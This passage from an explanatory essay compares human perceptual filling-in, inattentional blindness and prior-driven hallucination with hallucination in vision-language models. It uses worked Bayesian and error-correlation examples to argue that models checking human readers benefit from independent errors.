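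On the crucial trials, one disc was in full view and had no patch, while the other had its middle in the blind spot. Both looked continuous. The disc in full view was the safer choice because only the other could have an unseen patch. Even so, people were about 14% more likely to choose the one in the blind spot. When asked instead for the disc with a patch, they again made the worse choice, leaning towards the disc in full view even though it had no patch. People also slightly preferred discs elsewhere on the blind spot's side of an eye's view, but this accounts for only about a third of the effect.

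Ehinger and colleagues suggest tentatively that filled-in stripes seem reliable because no signal from the eye ever contradicts them. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* reports similar overconfidence in dim light at the centre of vision, where the eye lacks the receptors that work at night. But according to *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, people have low confidence in what they fill in when one object hides part of another. They seem to allow for missing information only when they can see that something is missing, as when a fence hides half of a cat.

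Experts can also miss what they aren't looking for. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), Robson and Tangen hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts missed a large one more often than novices did. They see this as a sign of expertise, because the analysts were filtering out detail irrelevant to whether two prints matched.

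That defence is fair when the unexpected object is a gorilla. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five such studies in radiology, notes that some used findings that matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. These misses are failures of attention, so they show the harm of searching for one thing more than the harm of having a prior about what scans contain. They still matter to anyone who wants a model to make human errors. A model trained on radiologists' reports may learn to leave out what they overlooked.

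### How much weight people give their expectations

People differ in how much they rely on expectation, so there is no single human weighting for a model to copy. Studies of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations, show that relying on expectation can help or harm.

In *Shift toward prior knowledge confers a perceptual advantage in early psychosis* (Teufel et al., 2015), people looked at pictures reduced to black and white blotches and tried to say which ones contained a person. They tried again after seeing a set of colour photographs that included the originals. According to the University of Cambridge's account, 18 people with very early signs of psychosis improved more than 16 healthy volunteers did. Among 40 other healthy people, those more prone to unusual experiences also tended to benefit more from the photographs.

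*Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) describes an experiment in which the expectation was misleading. Fifty-nine people listened for a faint tone in noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. At first the tone usually accompanied the checkerboard, but as the experiment went on, more and more trials had no tone. Everyone sometimes reported a tone when none had played. People who heard voices in daily life made this mistake more often and with more confidence, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. People with a psychotic illness who didn't hear voices were no more susceptible than healthy people who didn't hear voices.

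Powers and colleagues estimated how heavily each person weighted expectation relative to sound, using a number ν that is 1 when the two count equally. A simplified version of the calculation is:

belief in a tone = (ν × expectation + evidence) / (ν + 1)

Suppose the checkerboard leads a listener to expect a tone with a strength of 0.8, and the listener reports one whenever the belief exceeds 0.5.

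| Trial | Evidence | Belief when ν = 1 | Belief when ν = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very faint tone | 0.15 | 0.48, misses it | 0.58, hears it |
| No tone | 0.05 | 0.43, correctly hears nothing | 0.55, hallucinates |

Giving expectations more weight turns some misses into correct answers and some correct answers into hallucinations. Which effect matters more depends on how often there is a tone. In the study by Teufel and colleagues, the colour photographs were a reliable guide to the blotches, so relying on them helped. Teufel and colleagues expect the same tendency to cause trouble in most natural viewing. Expectations fit natural scenes well, but an ordinary view usually contains plenty of evidence already, so giving expectations extra weight adds little and can override that evidence.

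The comparison is limited because the two studies tested different people, and one used pictures while the other used sounds. Participants in the second study might also simply have been more willing to say yes. Powers and colleagues found that voice-hearers needed less evidence before reporting a tone, which they say may reflect poor monitoring of what is real. But brain areas that respond to tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported nothing. This suggests people were hearing something, and in the computer model, the difference between groups also lay in perception.

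Later work mostly supports a link between hallucination and reliance on expectation. In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the tone task online with 447 people, using pictures of spiders or flowers instead of a checkerboard. People more prone to hallucinations reported more false tones and relied more on expectation, while anxious people reported fewer false tones and relied less on expectation. Both effects were small. *Increased weighting on prior knowledge in Lewy body-associated visual hallucinations* used blotchy pictures like Teufel and colleagues' and reported a similar link in people whose visual hallucinations are caused by a brain disease.

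It is less clear which expectations matter. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* notes that some studies point to expectations people learn during the experiment, and others to a general expectation of hearing speech in noise. *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types of Prior Knowledge* links unusual perceptions and unusual beliefs to different kinds of expectation. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* supports the explanation based on strong priors but says there are alternatives. People with schizophrenia show a weaker bias than others when viewing the Necker cube, so a person may rely heavily on one expectation and lightly on another.

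None of this gives developers a human value of w to aim for. The right target is the weight the evidence warrants, which is 1 if the model has judged the likelihood ratio correctly.

### How people catch their own errors

People can check a doubtful impression by looking again. Suppose a glance at the worktop in (c) favours "no sink" by only 2 to 1. If the prior odds of a sink are 4 to 1, the viewer still favours a sink by 2 to 1. Two more such glances from other angles, if their errors are independent, bring the odds of a sink to 4 × (1/2)³ = 1/2, so the viewer now thinks there is probably no sink.

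Unlike taking a second look, running a model again on the same picture provides no new evidence. Cropping and enlarging the picture can provide some, but o4-mini often didn't use its tools for this.

People can also discover mistakes by acting on what they think they see. Someone who carries a cup to an imagined sink soon finds that it isn't there. A robot can test what it sees in the same way, and a model describing a photograph can at least ask the user to move the camera. But acting doesn't correct an error unless the person takes the result into account. The woman with Anton's syndrome walked into objects and still maintained that she could see.

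Taking notice involves reality monitoring, which means distinguishing what was perceived from what was imagined or supplied from memory. *Reality Monitoring* (Johnson and Raye, 1981) proposed that people do this using the typical features of their memories. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. This method can fail because the memory of a vivid daydream can have the features of a memory of a real event.

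People may judge whether they are seeing something or imagining it by how strong the signal is. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Dijkstra and Fleming asked people to imagine a striped pattern while looking for faint patterns in noise. People were more likely to report that a pattern was really there when they were imagining the same one. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds the imagined and perceived signals together and treats the result as real if it is strong enough. If the threshold were 1, a faint pattern of strength 0.7 and an imagined one of strength 0.4 would seem real together, although neither would alone. A later brain-imaging study by Dijkstra and colleagues, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), found that the strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, predicted these judgements.

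Models similarly report an artificially activated concept as visible more often when the activation is stronger. This doesn't show that they have reality monitoring, but it suggests that copying the human method would be a poor solution. A test based on strength fails when an expectation is strong and the evidence is weak, which is when a vision-language model most needs a test. The masking test is slower but doesn't depend on how vivid the claim is.

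Luthra says that AI models, unlike the brain, have no built-in way to check their output against their input. This is broadly true of a model that encodes a picture once and then writes. But Luthra overstates how well the brain checks itself, since people trusted the stripes in their blind spot more than the stripes they could see.

### Two readers who make the same mistakes

The main argument against humanlike priors applies when a model checks a person's work. Suppose a radiologist and a model each answer the same yes-or-no question about every scan. If the radiologist is wrong with probability p and the model with probability q, then:

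both wrong = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between the radiologist's errors and the model's, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If only one of them is wrong, they disagree and someone can take another look, but nobody notices if both are wrong. The radiologist is wrong 10% of the time in all of these invented examples.

| Model | Model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Disagreements |
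|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same errors | 10% | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| Shares some errors | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% |
| Errs independently | 10% | 0 | 1% | 18% |
| More accurate but humanlike | 5% | 0.6 | 4.4% | 6% |
| Less accurate but independent | 20% | 0 | 2% | 26% |

A model that makes exactly the radiologist's errors adds only false reassurance. In the last two rows, the model with four times the error rate leaves fewer than half as many errors unnoticed. It also produces four times as many disagreements, which help only if whoever settles them is usually right. A hospital without time to review a quarter of its scans might reasonably choose the humanlike model.

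Shared expectations can make two readers more likely to err on the same scans, even if neither sees the other's answer. Suppose that 5% of scans are unusual, and that each reader is wrong about 60% of these and 7.4% of the rest, or about 10% overall. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group. Both readers would then be wrong on 2.3% of all scans, more than twice the 1% expected if their errors were fully independent. Nearly four fifths of these shared errors would be on the unusual scans, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

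Differing from people isn't useful in itself. Current models already make errors with altered animals that people rarely make, and a person gains little from a second opinion that is wrong half the time about something they can see clearly. The argument for differing also doesn't apply when the model works alone, as when it describes a kitchen to a blind person. In that case, only the model's accuracy and how clearly it marks its guesses matter.

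### Knowing what people expect

A defender of humanlike priors might reply that people and models need shared expectations in order to communicate. Writers leave out details that readers will assume, such as a car's four tyres. A model that couldn't predict these assumptions would either include every detail or leave out the wrong ones.

Information theory measures how much a reader learns from a statement. A reader who gives a statement probability p gains −log₂(p) bits on learning that it is true. Suppose a reader thinks that one pictured bird in 10,000 has three legs. This reader gains about 0.0001 bits on learning that a peacock has two legs, but about 13 bits on learning that it has three. A good caption therefore mentions the number of legs if it is three, but not if it is two.

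A model can use the reader's expectations to write that caption, though, without using them to count the legs. If those expectations decide the count, the caption will leave out the one fact worth reporting. Radiologists likewise try to judge a scan on its merits even when they know that the referring doctor suspects pneumonia. Wiesmann and Võ found that people's beliefs about where objects belong differed from counts in labelled photographs, so a model could use the counts to judge what is probably there and people's beliefs to decide what to mention.

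A model may not learn this separation from captions alone, because captions mix what the picture showed with what the writer thought worth mentioning. The writers rarely called a baby white, and that choice reflected their own defaults as much as the photographs.

### Whether AI hallucination is the same as human perception

Barros argues that hallucination is inherent in any intelligence that predicts from incomplete data, whether a brain or a language model. Both fill gaps and can be confidently wrong. The main difference Barros acknowledges is that people can check one sense against another or turn on a light, while text models have learned only from text. Luthra likewise describes hallucination as a by-product of inference that occurs when expectations overpower weak evidence.

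The comparison is partly right. Bayes' rule can describe both a person who hears a tone that isn't there and a model that reports a sink that isn't in the image as giving too much weight to expectation. Luthra cites work in which strengthening the image's influence on a model's answer reduced hallucination, as this description would predict. But Bayes' rule can equally describe a doctor who trusts a first impression too much, or a badly tuned spam filter, so fitting the person and the model to the same formula doesn't mean the same process is at work in both.

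The processes look different in detail. Barros and Luthra both base the human side of the comparison on predictive processing, a theory that is still disputed, while a typical vision-language model predicts words, not images. Neither paper tests the comparison directly. Barros's is purely theoretical, and Luthra's experiment measures how stable features are inside a language model, not whether feedback reduces hallucination.

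A person who hallucinates also has an experience, and the brain scans from the tone experiment are consistent with this. A model's hallucination is a statement, which can be wrong even when the model has taken in the right information, such as an animal's fifth leg. The nearest human equivalent may be someone who sees three legs and says "two" out of habit. Some mirages might involve false visual content inside the model, which would be closer to a human hallucination, but this is still a hypothesis.

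Barros goes further and concludes that a system that never hallucinated could never infer or imagine anything. This conflates making a guess with presenting it as an observation. A model that marks the sink in (b) as a guess has gone beyond its data, as any intelligent system must, but it has not hallucinated.
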